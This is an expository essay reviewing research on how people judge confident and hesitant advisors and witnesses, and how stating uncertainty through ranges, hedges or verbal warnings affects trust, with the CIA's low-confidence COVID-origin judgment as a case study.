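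You can tell a better advisor from a worse one more easily if you consider how confident you were when they agreed or disagreed with you. On rounds where you are 90% sure, and rightly so, the better advisor agrees with you 74% of the time and the worse one 58%. On rounds where you are only 55% sure, they agree with you 53% and 51% of the time, so you learn almost nothing about which is better. It therefore makes sense to hold a disagreement against someone mainly when you were sure of your answer. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do this, and in the experiment, people who received no feedback learned to value accurate advisors and advisors whose confidence matched their accuracy.

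The method fails when people share their mistakes. A third advisor who is right 70% of the time, as you are, and wrong on exactly the same rounds would agree with you every time and seem perfect, while the one who is right 80% of the time would agree with you on only 62% of rounds. Confidence can make this worse, because someone who corrects you when you are confidently wrong will seem especially ignorant. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung gave participants advisors whose judgments were linked to the participants' own, and trust was distorted as this reasoning predicts.

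If two people pick up the same false claim from the same news sources, each will take the other's agreement as a sign of good judgment and think less of anyone who denies the claim. An outsider might call this tribal loyalty, but it could equally be a sensible inference from evidence that they wrongly think is independent.

A sensible inference, though, should not extend to other topics, at least once people have better evidence about who is good at them. Joseph Marks and colleagues tested this in "Epistemic spillovers" (2019). Participants learned about other people's political opinions and how well those people could sort geometric shapes into categories. They then chose whom to consult on further shapes, and could earn money by sorting them correctly. Political agreement has no obvious bearing on sorting shapes, and participants had already seen who was good at it.

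Participants still preferred to hear from people who shared their politics, and those people influenced them more. They also wrongly thought their political allies were better at sorting shapes. This suggests that loyalty influenced them by raising their estimate of their allies' ability. They probably felt they were consulting an expert, much as Cohen's participants felt they were judging a welfare programme on its merits.

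### A judgment held with "low confidence"

Listeners can also interpret an expression of doubt to suit their side. On 25 January 2025 the CIA, which had previously taken no side, announced that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. It said that it had "low confidence" in this judgment and that both origins remained plausible. Its analysts had reviewed the existing evidence at the Biden administration's request, and President Trump's new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the assessment's release.

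When intelligence analysts say they have low confidence in an estimate, they mean that its basis is weak, whereas in everyday speech a person with low confidence in a claim doubts it. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* that probability is the chance that a statement is true, and analytic confidence is how sound a basis the analyst has for estimating that chance. Two analysts might each give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, one after a rigorous study that shows an even race and the other after hardly looking at it. The first should have much more analytic confidence.

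An analyst can be nearly certain and still have low confidence in this sense. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden recalls having no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But the CIA couldn't find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing the fuel, so he gave Bush the judgment with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and that he would not attack.

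Friedman and Zeckhauser think a single label for analytic confidence is too vague because it covers at least three things: how far the judgment rests on evidence about the case rather than on prior assumptions, how widely reasonable analysts could differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. An analyst who reports "low confidence" about how COVID-19 began might be relying mostly on general beliefs about how pandemics start, might have good evidence that supports several readings, or might expect records from laboratories in Wuhan to settle the matter.

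The Associated Press accurately reported that the CIA thought the virus most likely came from a laboratory but had low confidence in this finding. If research and nature are the only possible origins, the more likely one has a probability above 50%, however thin the evidence, so "low confidence" here doesn't mean "probably not". But a reader who didn't know the term's technical meaning could easily conclude that the agency half disbelieved itself.

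Politicians who liked the conclusion tended to leave out the weakness of the evidence. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who had taken the laboratory theory seriously since early 2020, welcomed the conclusion and said the most important thing now was to make China pay. In April the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 website with a page titled, without qualification, "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19". China rejected even the judgement that a laboratory origin was probable. Its embassy in Washington accused the United States of politicising the question and urged people to stay away from conspiracy theories.

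Someone who dismissed the CIA's judgment because it was made with low confidence would have to dismiss an earlier one too. In 2021 four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, also with low confidence, that the virus most likely had a natural origin. Because both judgments carried the same qualification, a listener who hears honest caution in one and embarrassing weakness in the other is reacting to the conclusion.

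The label should affect how people act on the estimate. Even a 20% chance that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic would be a good reason to make laboratories safer without waiting for better evidence. Punishing a country is different, because many people, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note, think it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete evidence, even when the suspicion is strong. Bush had a strong suspicion about al-Kibar but did not attack it, for much the same reason.

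## Do confident speakers lose credibility when they are wrong?

Ana tells her colleagues that a restaurant is "definitely" open, Ben says "I think" it is, and it turns out to be shut. If listeners treat confidence as evidence of knowledge, Ana should lose more credibility than Ben, and her colleagues should be slower to trust her the next time she says "definitely". If confidence is mainly a bid for status, she may keep the status it won her.

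The earlier example of honest speakers and bluffers shows why a confident mistake should damage credibility more than a hesitant one. The honest speaker makes confident mistakes on 20% of claims, and the bluffer, who always sounds sure, makes them on 50%. After one such mistake, the chance that the speaker is honest falls from 50% to 29% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5)). The speaker's next confident claim then has only a 53% chance of being right, compared with 67% if the speaker had sounded unsure when making the mistake.

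### Witnesses who get a detail wrong

Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues looked for this penalty in imaginary court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). People compared two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one hesitant. According to The Psychologist, people found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they found the hesitant one more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident and both witnesses had made it, so people presumably used it to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence.

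Distracted listeners may not hold a confident error against the speaker, even when they learn of it. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, describe an experiment by Tenney's group in which two witnesses accuse different boys of hitting a ball through a window. Both say they know it was sunny. One also claims to know that the ball was red, while the other thinks it may have been blue. Adults at first tended to believe the witness who was certain of everything. When they learned that it had been sunny but the ball was white, they came to favour the witness who had hesitated about the colour. Five- and six-year-olds did not switch, and neither did adults who had to do a second task at the same time.

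Younger children do better when the mismatch is easier to see. In one experiment by Birch and colleagues, two people named the contents of closed boxes with equal certainty, but only one of them had looked inside. Children from about age four preferred to learn from the one who had looked. Children also gave confident speakers the benefit of the doubt. In early trials of a similar experiment, nobody had looked inside, but some children explained a confident speaker's certainty by saying, "She must have peeked inside before."

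### When listeners have to pay for the facts

People in these experiments hear about the error whether or not they ask. Sah and colleagues ran two studies of what happens when the facts are harder to get.

In the first, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each photograph, participants spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound bands, saw which band their advisor favoured, and could then revise their answer. They earned lottery tickets for $100 prizes based on their accuracy, measured with a version of the quadratic score. Each participant had one fictional advisor, whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30% and who was either right or wrong about the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these. For the last five, every advisor gave correct advice without stating confidence,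 and participants got no feedback.

Participants then rated how competent, trustworthy and reliable their advisor was, among other qualities. The table gives the average ratings, where higher means more credible.

| Advisor's record | About 95% confident | About 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the credibility of advisors who were right by 0.33 points and lowered that of advisors who were wrong by 0.61. An advisor could therefore expect to gain credibility from sounding sure only if they were at least 65% likely to end up in the first group.

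But participants cared most about accuracy, and they punished overconfidence rather than all poor calibration. The hesitant advisor with the perfect record was badly underconfident, since a well-calibrated advisor who says "30%" each time would be right five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. Participants still rated the hesitant advisor far above both of the advisors who were wrong.

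Participants thought less of the advisor who had been confidently wrong than of the one who had been hesitantly wrong, but they followed both advisors' estimates about equally. The weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and the advisor's confidence made no reliable difference to either figure. The overall average of 0.71 was well above the usual 0.39, probably because participants knew that their advisors had seen full-length pictures.

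Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, suspect that the design explains this. Each advisor was either always right or always wrong during the feedback, so participants had nothing to gain by tracking confidence from one photograph to the next. Stanciu and Fiser then gave people a reason to track it. Sixty participants watched pairs of fictional advisors make 120 judgments about where an alien was hiding, and saw the answer each time. They then had to bet on one advisor when the two disagreed.

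Suppose that two advisors are each right 70% of the time, but one averages 85% confidence and the other 70%. When the first says "85%" and the second says "75%", a careful listener should mark the first down to about 70% and follow the second. Participants noticed overconfidence to some degree, since more confident advisors had more influence only when they were also well calibrated, but they did not reliably correct individual statements in this way.

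In the second study by Sah and colleagues, 377 participants each saw five photographs. Some learned for free how accurate the advisor had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect answer earned only two tickets.

When feedback was free, the lowest ratings again went to confident advisors who were wrong, at 2.39 against 2.98 for hesitant advisors who were wrong. Accurate advisors gained almost nothing by sounding confident, at 4.41 against 4.27 for hesitant ones. On these figures, sounding confident would raise an advisor's expected rating only if the advisor had at least an 81% chance of having an accurate record.

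Participants who received no feedback on advisors' accuracy favoured the confident ones. They rated confident advisors at 3.54 and hesitant ones at 3.20, and the weight of advice was 0.93 for confident advisors and 0.60 for hesitant ones. Their ratings of confident advisors were much lower than those given by other participants who had seen a confident advisor be right, but they still moved almost all the way to the confident advisors' estimates. The presumption of calibration therefore seems nearly complete when people use advice, but only partial when they rate the advisor.

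Participants who could buy feedback did so only 22% of the time, and they bought less of it on the advisors who most needed checking. Those with a confident advisor paid to check an average of 0.63 photographs out of five, compared with 1.58 for those with a hesitant advisor. Confident advisors again had more influence, with a weight of 0.77 against 0.54 for hesitant advisors. This difference came entirely from participants who bought no feedback, although they may have been more trusting to begin with. People who presume that confidence is warranted have little reason to pay for a check, so they may not find out when it is unwarranted.

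These results help explain why Tenney's group found that overconfidence backfires and Price and Stone found that people prefer it. Feedback restrains overconfidence only if listeners can tell from it that the speaker was overconfident. Tenney's participants learned of one plain error. Price and Stone's two financial advisors favoured the same direction for each of the 24 stocks, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, saying "80%" instead of "65%". Both favoured the right direction for 18 stocks, so the overconfident advisor's number was closer to what happened on those 18 and further away on only six. A student who scored the forecasts one at a time would prefer the overconfident advisor. The students also made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had less reason to examine the forecasts closely.

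### Confidence shown in manner

In *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013), Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that group members did not give overconfident people lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately, even after getting clear, objective information about how well each person had done. The paper followed up the finding that overconfident people gain status, and confident people did have higher status before the group got this information. In three studies, the researchers either measured people's overconfidence in groups or manipulated it through tone of voice and posture.

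The witnesses in Tenney's experiments stated their certainty in words, while the people in Kennedy's study mostly showed it in their manner. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this explains the different results. Kennedy's co-authors, Anderson and Moore, also worked on the 2019 paper.

Participants chose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Their score would be averaged with their partner's to set the odds of winning a $50 prize, so they had a reason to choose someone skilled. Some participants read statements from two candidates about a practice round. One candidate was confident of having done better than the vast majority of people, and the other thought they had probably scored below average. Other participants watched the candidates talk about topics such as where they were from. The confident candidate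 sat expansively or upright and spoke in a firm voice, while the cautious one hunched, looked down and spoke softly. After making their first choice, participants learned that both candidates had done equally badly (or, in the laboratory version, that both were average) and chose again. The table shows how many picked the confident candidate each time.

| Experiment | Words, before results | Words, after | Manner, before results | Manner, after |
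|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, online (444 participants) | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Women, online (311) | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Men, in a laboratory (256) | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

Candidates who had stated their confidence lost their lead, and candidates who had only acted confident kept it. However, in the experiment with female candidates, participants' desire to work with the confident one fell by about the same amount in both conditions, 1.7 points on a six-point scale when she had used words and 1.6 when she had not. The difference came from the cautious candidate, whose rating hardly moved if she had predicted a poor score but fell by 0.7 points if she had only looked timid. Part of the reversal was therefore a reward for an accurate warning rather than a punishment for boasting. In the laboratory, where the results were less bad, boasting in words lowered the confident candidate's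 rating clearly more than acting confident did.

Tenney and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability, the ability to credibly claim that one didn't mean something. A low score disproves the statement "I did better than most people," but a relaxed posture contains no specific claim to disprove and is hard to quote back. In another experiment, both candidates did poorly and then denied ever having been confident. Participants rated the confident candidate and his denial at 3.6 out of 6 when he had shown confidence only in his manner, and at 2.3 when he had put it in writing.

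The researchers tested whether people forgive a confident manner simply because they find it attractive. They showed 536 people the same 20-second videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one nodding and tapping smoothly, the other hesitating. Half of the viewers thought the men were taking the emotion test, and half thought they were rating products. After learning that both men had done badly on the test, 63% of those who thought they had watched product ratings still chose the confident man, compared with 47% of those who thought they had watched the test. The same behaviour hurt him more when viewers could connect it to the task he had failed, but even then they chose him about as often as the cautious man, who had done no better.

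This is a problem for the view that confidence is evidence, because manner matters a great deal in first impressions, as it did in the Munich interviews. Confidence conveyed through manner persuades people but gives them little to check later.

### Broken commitments and good excuses

Speakers may lose more credibility when a checkable statement proves wrong if they have vouched for it. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues proposed in 2017 that expressing confidence is a commitment. A speaker who says "definitely" invites listeners to rely on the claim and risks their reputation if it is wrong, while saying "I suppose" carries very little risk. On this account, listeners can reasonably believe confident speakers because a speaker with poor evidence would be unwise to take that risk.

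How well this works depends on how often listeners discover errors. Suppose a speaker gains 10 points from being believed and loses 40 for each confident error that listeners discover. If they discover every error, a speaker with a 90% chance of being right can expect to lose 4 points by sounding sure, which is less than the 10 gained. A guesser with a 50% chance can expect to lose 20, and should hedge. But if listeners discover only one error in three, the guesser's expected loss falls to about 7 points, and bluffing becomes worthwhile.

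In Vullioud and colleagues' main evidence, as summarised in *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), listeners penalized a mistaken speaker more if they had trusted the speaker for being confident than if they had done so for another reason, such as a good record. Disappointment alone can't explain the difference, because both groups of listeners had ended up believing something false, but the speaker who had sounded confident had also broken a kind of promise.

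Listeners may excuse a confident speaker who was wrong through no fault of their own. If Ana said a restaurant was "definitely" open because she had phoned and been told so, her confidence was reasonable, even if she arrived to find that a pipe had burst. MacCoun and colleagues found in 2008 that a witness's credibility depended on whether the witness had been justified in believing what they said. *Speaker trustworthiness* repeated one of their experiments and added the opposite case, a confident claim that is right by luck.

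In both experiments, about 110 people read statements from two witnesses to a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault. Both identified the same man as a passenger, but only one did so confidently. Participants rated each witness from 1 to 6 and chose whose account to believe, and they did both again each time they learned something new.

| What participants had learned | Confident witness's rating | Hesitant witness's rating | Believed the confident witness |
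|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment:* the statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The man had an identical twin, a friend of the driver | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Second experiment:* the statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| The passenger had his back turned throughout | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

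Because of the twin, participants almost fully excused the confident witness's mistake. His credibility rating ended slightly below where it began, whereas in the 2008 experiment it had recovered completely. In the second experiment, the confident witness was right, but he lost credibility when security-camera footage showed that he could not have seen the face he claimed to recognise. His final rating was lower than that of the confident witness who had good reason for his mistake.

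This is the best evidence that listeners treat confidence as a claim about how strong the speaker's grounds are, and don't simply get angry at errors. They also don't penalize underconfidence. The hesitant witness lost no credibility when he turned out to be right, perhaps because he hadn't committed himself to anything.

But the researchers told participants about the twin as a fact. Outside an experiment, the person who was wrong usually supplies the excuse, and has a motive to find one. An overconfident forecaster can nearly always name an event that nobody could have foreseen. Listeners who are ready to forgive unlucky experts may also forgive bluffers unless they can check what the speaker knew at the time. A court also makes people think about evidence more than they might in everyday conversation.

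### Where mistakes come to light

Sah and colleagues point out that conditions for punishing overconfidence are nearly ideal in weather forecasting and sports tipping, where people make many specific predictions and everyone soon learns the results. Anyone who keeps count will notice before long if a forecaster who says "90%" is right only half the time. An employer may also find out that a new recruit can't do what they claimed. In an experiment by Tenney and Barbara Spellman, people at first preferred overconfident job applicants, but passed them over after learning they had exaggerated a crucial skill, even though the other applicants were no better at it.

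Management consultants and political candidates face much weaker checks. Their predictions are often vague or conditional, and the results may take years. If a consultant says with total confidence that a reorganisation will "strengthen the company", next year's profits could hardly prove the claim wrong. On questions of taste or values, there may be no result that could show a speaker was wrong.

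Speakers sometimes give up this protection. Kenneth Adelman, a former American official, forecast that the war in Iraq would be a "cakewalk". Nathan Meikle, one of Tenney's co-authors, observes in Medical Xpress (2018) that predictions about the future usually leave room for denial, but that this word left virtually none, since even one death could count against it. A listener can try to leave other speakers less room for denial by asking what result would show that they were wrong, and by when.

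Feedback also has to reach someone who can act on it. A used-car buyer soon learns whether the dealer's assurances were true, but may not need another car for ten years, so the dealer loses nothing unless the buyer warns other people. A financial advisor's clients stay longer and see many results, but luck affects each result so much that they may need years of records to tell overconfidence from misfortune. Colleagues who have lunch together every day can judge each other more easily because they see the same person's claims tested repeatedly, provided they remember who made them. Even so, the prospect of a penalty may not make speakers more careful.

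Jurors in real trials lack the feedback that made mock witnesses lose credibility. They hear a witness identify the defendant, but nobody can tell them whether an earlier identification by the same witness was correct. The witness's confidence may also come from someone else. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how, before people understood the danger, a police officer might tell a witness who had hesitantly picked out a suspect that the choice was clearly right. By the trial, the witness could be honestly certain but wrong, and the jury might convict on that testimony alone. DNA tests later exposed some of these mistakes, but too late for the jurors to discount the testimony.

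## Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

Ben will be glad he said "I think it's open, but we might want to check" if the restaurant turns out to be shut. But his colleagues must decide whether to listen to him before they know, and they may prefer Ana's "definitely". Advisors, officials and scientists often worry that their audiences will also prefer a more confident speaker. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty a cornerstone of rationality but thought people and organisations don't want it.

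Admitting doubt can change how much people trust the speaker, how strongly they believe the claim, and whether they act on it, but these don't always change together. People can believe a hedged claim less without trusting the speaker less. Suppose Ben says there is a 70% chance that a restaurant is open, and a colleague who would have taken a plain "it's open" as certain becomes 70% sure. Her belief is 30 points lower only because she took Ben at his word, and she may trust him more for his honesty. She may still walk to the restaurant if it is around the corner, but stay in the office if it is a mile away.

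### Advice about uncertain events

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 people. In many of them, participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with an advisor's help. Some advisors sounded unsure of themselves: "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win." Others sounded confident but gave uncertain advice, such as giving the Cubs a 57% chance of winning, calling them "more likely" to win, or predicting a range of 197 to 217 total points in a basketball game. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

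Advisors got lower ratings when they said "I am not sure", but not when they gave probabilities or ranges, which sometimes earned them higher ratings than simply predicting a winner or a score. When participants had to choose between two advisors, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. However, people disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably", according to Chicago Booth Review.

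An advisor who says "I am not sure" is admitting a gap in their own knowledge, while one who says "a 57% chance" is describing the uncertainty of the game itself. Gaertig and Simmons based the advice in their studies on betting markets, so 57% was probably close to the best estimate anyone could give. Someone who flatly says the Cubs will win is claiming knowledge that nobody has. "Probably" may do badly because it is vague and listeners can't tell which kind of doubt the advisor means.

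Sports fans know games are unpredictable, though, so they may be unusually tolerant of a forecast given as a percentage. A librarian who says there is a 57% chance a book is on the shelf would probably make a worse impression, because the librarian could go and check.

Ratings also don't measure whether people follow the advice. Gaertig and Simmons tested that in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), with 12 studies and 17,615 participants. In a typical study, American football fans predicted the total points in several upcoming games and then saw a statistical model's predictions. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. The other half also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points. For each game, participants submitted either their own prediction or the model's and earned a bonus for accuracy.

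In 11 of the 12 studies, people chose the advisor's forecast more often when it came with an interval, although some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern was similar for human advisors and for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. It also held when participants could move part of the way towards the advice instead of choosing between forecasts. It did not depend on whether the interval was 75% or 95%, how good the advice was, or whether people knew the advisor's record.

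Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. People may not believe an advisor who claims to know exactly what will happen, and an interval lets them check their own guess. Suppose a fan predicts 75 points and the model predicts 45. With only those two numbers, the fan may think the model could easily be off by 30 points. If he learns that the model gives a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points, he can see that his guess is outside the likely range. He may then switch to the model's forecast because he is less sure of his own, without trusting the model any more than before. An interval could therefore make people more willing to act on advice even if it did nothing for the advisor's reputation.

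### Which hedges persuade

In everyday advice, people usually express uncertainty with phrases like "I'd guess", "it might be" or "arguably" rather than with numbers. Researchers have found it hard to establish what effect these hedges have. In the 1980s the anthropologist William O'Barr examined more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged more, and said "uh" more often, than judges and expert witnesses did. Later experimenters often tested hedges together with fillers like "uh", so they couldn't tell which of them hurt the speaker. When researchers tested hedges alone, some found that they weakened a message and others found no effect.

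Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, argue that earlier researchers got different results because they treated all hedges alike. In the first of six studies, they wrote 26 versions of the sentence "This will be a great grill", each with a different hedge. Fifteen people rated how good the grill seemed and how likely they were to buy it, and 21 others rated how confident the speaker sounded.

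Hedges that suggested a higher probability persuaded more, as expected, since "probably" claims more than "possibly". Ratings averaged about 5.0 out of 7 for hedges at the high end and 4.4 for those at the low end. More surprisingly, hedges containing "I", "me" or "my" scored 4.9, compared with 4.5 for impersonal ones. "It seems to me that the battery is the problem" claims no more than the same sentence without "to me", and may claim less, because it presents the diagnosis as one person's opinion. Oba and Berger explain that speakers who attach themselves to a claim sound more confident of it. Ratings of the speakers' confidence fitted this explanation, as did the later studies, some of which measured real choices, such as whether participants would pick a longer article to read after seeing someone recommend it.

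The first study had few raters, and the effect of the personal wording barely reached statistical significance. The explanation also doesn't cover every case, since "I am not sure" contains "I" but makes advisors look worse. A pronoun presumably helps only when it shows that the speaker stands behind the claim.

Some expressions of certainty may do little to increase trust. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared statements that mention certainty with plain ones in nine studies with 2,784 people. In the first, participants imagined two men in a pub. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says he is certain that another town is 50 miles away. Of the participants, 58% thought Alfred sounded more confident. Across the studies, people often judged plain statements more believable and more firmly based on evidence.

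Teigen and Juanchich point out that nobody says "I am certain it is raining" unless someone has questioned it. Mentioning certainty therefore suggests that the matter is in dispute and that the speaker is making a judgment, not just reporting a fact. Listeners normally assume that a plain statement is true, so a booster such as "I am certain" may add little.

Adding "certain" to a number can also make it sound less exact, even if the speaker intends the opposite. Most participants took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to all 600 people at risk.

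People also found "I am certain" less credible than "it is certain", which seems to contradict Oba and Berger's finding about personal wording. The difference may come from the topic. Whether a grill is great is partly a matter of opinion, so it helps to know that someone holds that opinion. The distance to a town can be measured, and "I am certain" suggests that the speaker is relying on memory. If so, Ana might do better to drop "definitely" and just say "It's open", although Teigen and Juanchich tested "certain", not "definitely".

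### Ranges and warnings in public statistics

Official statistics are a harder test than sports forecasts, because people often assume that a government office knows the answer. When the office reports the number of unemployed people, it is estimating from a survey, but news reports usually leave out the margin of error.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others were told in words that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings across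 the three topics, on seven-point scales.

| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but had no reliable effect on trust in the number or its source. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

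Readers had some reason to react this way. The range in the unemployment text shows that the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than about 5%. The phrase "somewhat higher or lower" was meant to describe the same uncertainty, but it could mean 5% or 50%, and someone who imagines a large error should trust the number less.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The verbal warning also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, but the range hardly affected it.

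The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about the labour market saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". About 1,500 of them answered questions afterwards. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" alone had no detectable effect on readers' answers, including how certain they thought the figure was, so a journalist who relies only on that word may not get the uncertainty across.

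These results should reassure statisticians worried about their reputation, but it is less clear that readers made proper use of the ranges. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no reliable difference to how uncertain the number seemed. In the third, readers learned that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The real fall could have been tiny or almost twice the headline figure, yet people trusted the number about as much as when they saw no range. When other readers saw the same limits as "±99,000", trust in the number dropped by about half a point. Readers who understood both versions should have reacted to them the same way. Some people may keep trusting a number with a range because they don't think about what the range means.

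In the fourth experiment, about migration to the UK, people who favoured immigration trusted the official figure more than opponents did, but both groups reacted similarly to uncertainty. The effect of uncertainty on trust may still depend on whether the evidence agrees with what people already believe, as Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*.

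Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). They told 10,519 people that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain.

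The sample was large enough to detect very small effects. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the warning lowered it by 0.26. The warning also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.12 points, while the range had no reliable effect on trust in them. Reactions were similar in most countries, although the range lowered trust in the number more in South Korea than elsewhere.

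Kerr and colleagues tested whether people forgive uncertainty about the future more readily, since nobody can know it, and found no difference in trust. The 2,309 participants, all in the UK, read about either the past week's daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. In both cases, verbal warnings lowered trust in the number but not in its source, and ranges lowered neither.

In an earlier study cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. In Kerr and colleagues' own two studies, stating uncertainty never increased trust. They also didn't measure what people would do with the information. A 75-year-old who learns that the risk of needing hospital care could be as high as 34% has good reason to be more careful, however much she trusts the figure of 17%.

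### Margins of error and disagreements among experts

A margin of error is only one kind of scientific uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, distinguish four:

- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, as when a reporter writes that more research is needed.
- Technical uncertainty is a range, a probability or a margin of error.
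- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or conflict between studies.
- Scientific uncertainty is the possibility that future research will overturn even the best current findings.

A review of 68 experiments with 38,947 participants found that most of the harm to credibility or belief occurred in experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement. Presenting it that way never had a positive effect, while giving ranges or probabilities had either positive effects or none.

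*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. It grouped gaps in knowledge with the general limits of science as "epistemic" uncertainty. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant, some only barely.

| Kind of uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes and beliefs | Intention to act |
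|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge (epistemic) | +0.09* | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Margins of error (technical) | −0.06 | −0.15* | +0.04 |
| Disagreement (consensus) | −0.08 | −0.12* | −0.12 |

In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies of whether communicating uncertainty affects trust in the source and found no overall effect. Twenty-three of the studies had individually found no effect. There was also no overall effect across the seven studies without major design flaws.

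The two meta-analyses are easy to reconcile. Guo and colleagues combined the credibility of the information with that of the source, while Dries and colleagues counted only the source. The one positive effect Guo and colleagues found, 0.09 for admitting epistemic uncertainty, is also tiny. It means that a randomly chosen reader who saw such an admission would give a higher credibility rating than a randomly chosen reader who didn't about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

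Dries and colleagues also found problems with the experiments. Some supposedly certain messages already contained uncertainty, and others left it unmentioned without claiming to be certain. Most studies used made-up situations with no real communicator. Readers may react differently to a health agency they have relied on, or quarrelled with, for years.

An average effect of zero can also result from opposing effects that cancel out. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. In one study it cites, 66% of participants thought a source was more honest because it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers. An agency already known for its competence might therefore gain trust by admitting uncertainty, while one whose competence people doubt might lose trust, although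 nobody has shown that this explains the averages.

The figures from Guo and colleagues don't settle whether disagreement does more damage than a margin of error. The two had similar effects on attitudes and beliefs, but the figure for margins of error rests on only three results. Direct comparisons are more informative. In research described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, people thought the source less credible when half the experts asserted a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain.

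The Brier score helps explain why this reaction is sensible. Suppose ten experts all say that there is a 50% chance of a link. Each gets a penalty of 0.25, whether or not the link exists. Now suppose five say 95% and five say 5%. The average is still 50%, so a listener who knows nothing else should think the link as likely as before. But five of the experts will get a penalty of 0.90, which raises the average penalty to 0.45. The listener knows that half of the experts are badly wrong but not which half, so it is reasonable to trust each of them less.

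A margin of error also suggests that someone has measured the uncertainty and found a limit to it. Disagreement has no obvious limit, and it makes it easy for people to side with whichever expert they like. Guo and colleagues offer another possible reason, which they say still needs testing. People may blame gaps in knowledge on the complexity of the world but blame disagreements on the scientists.

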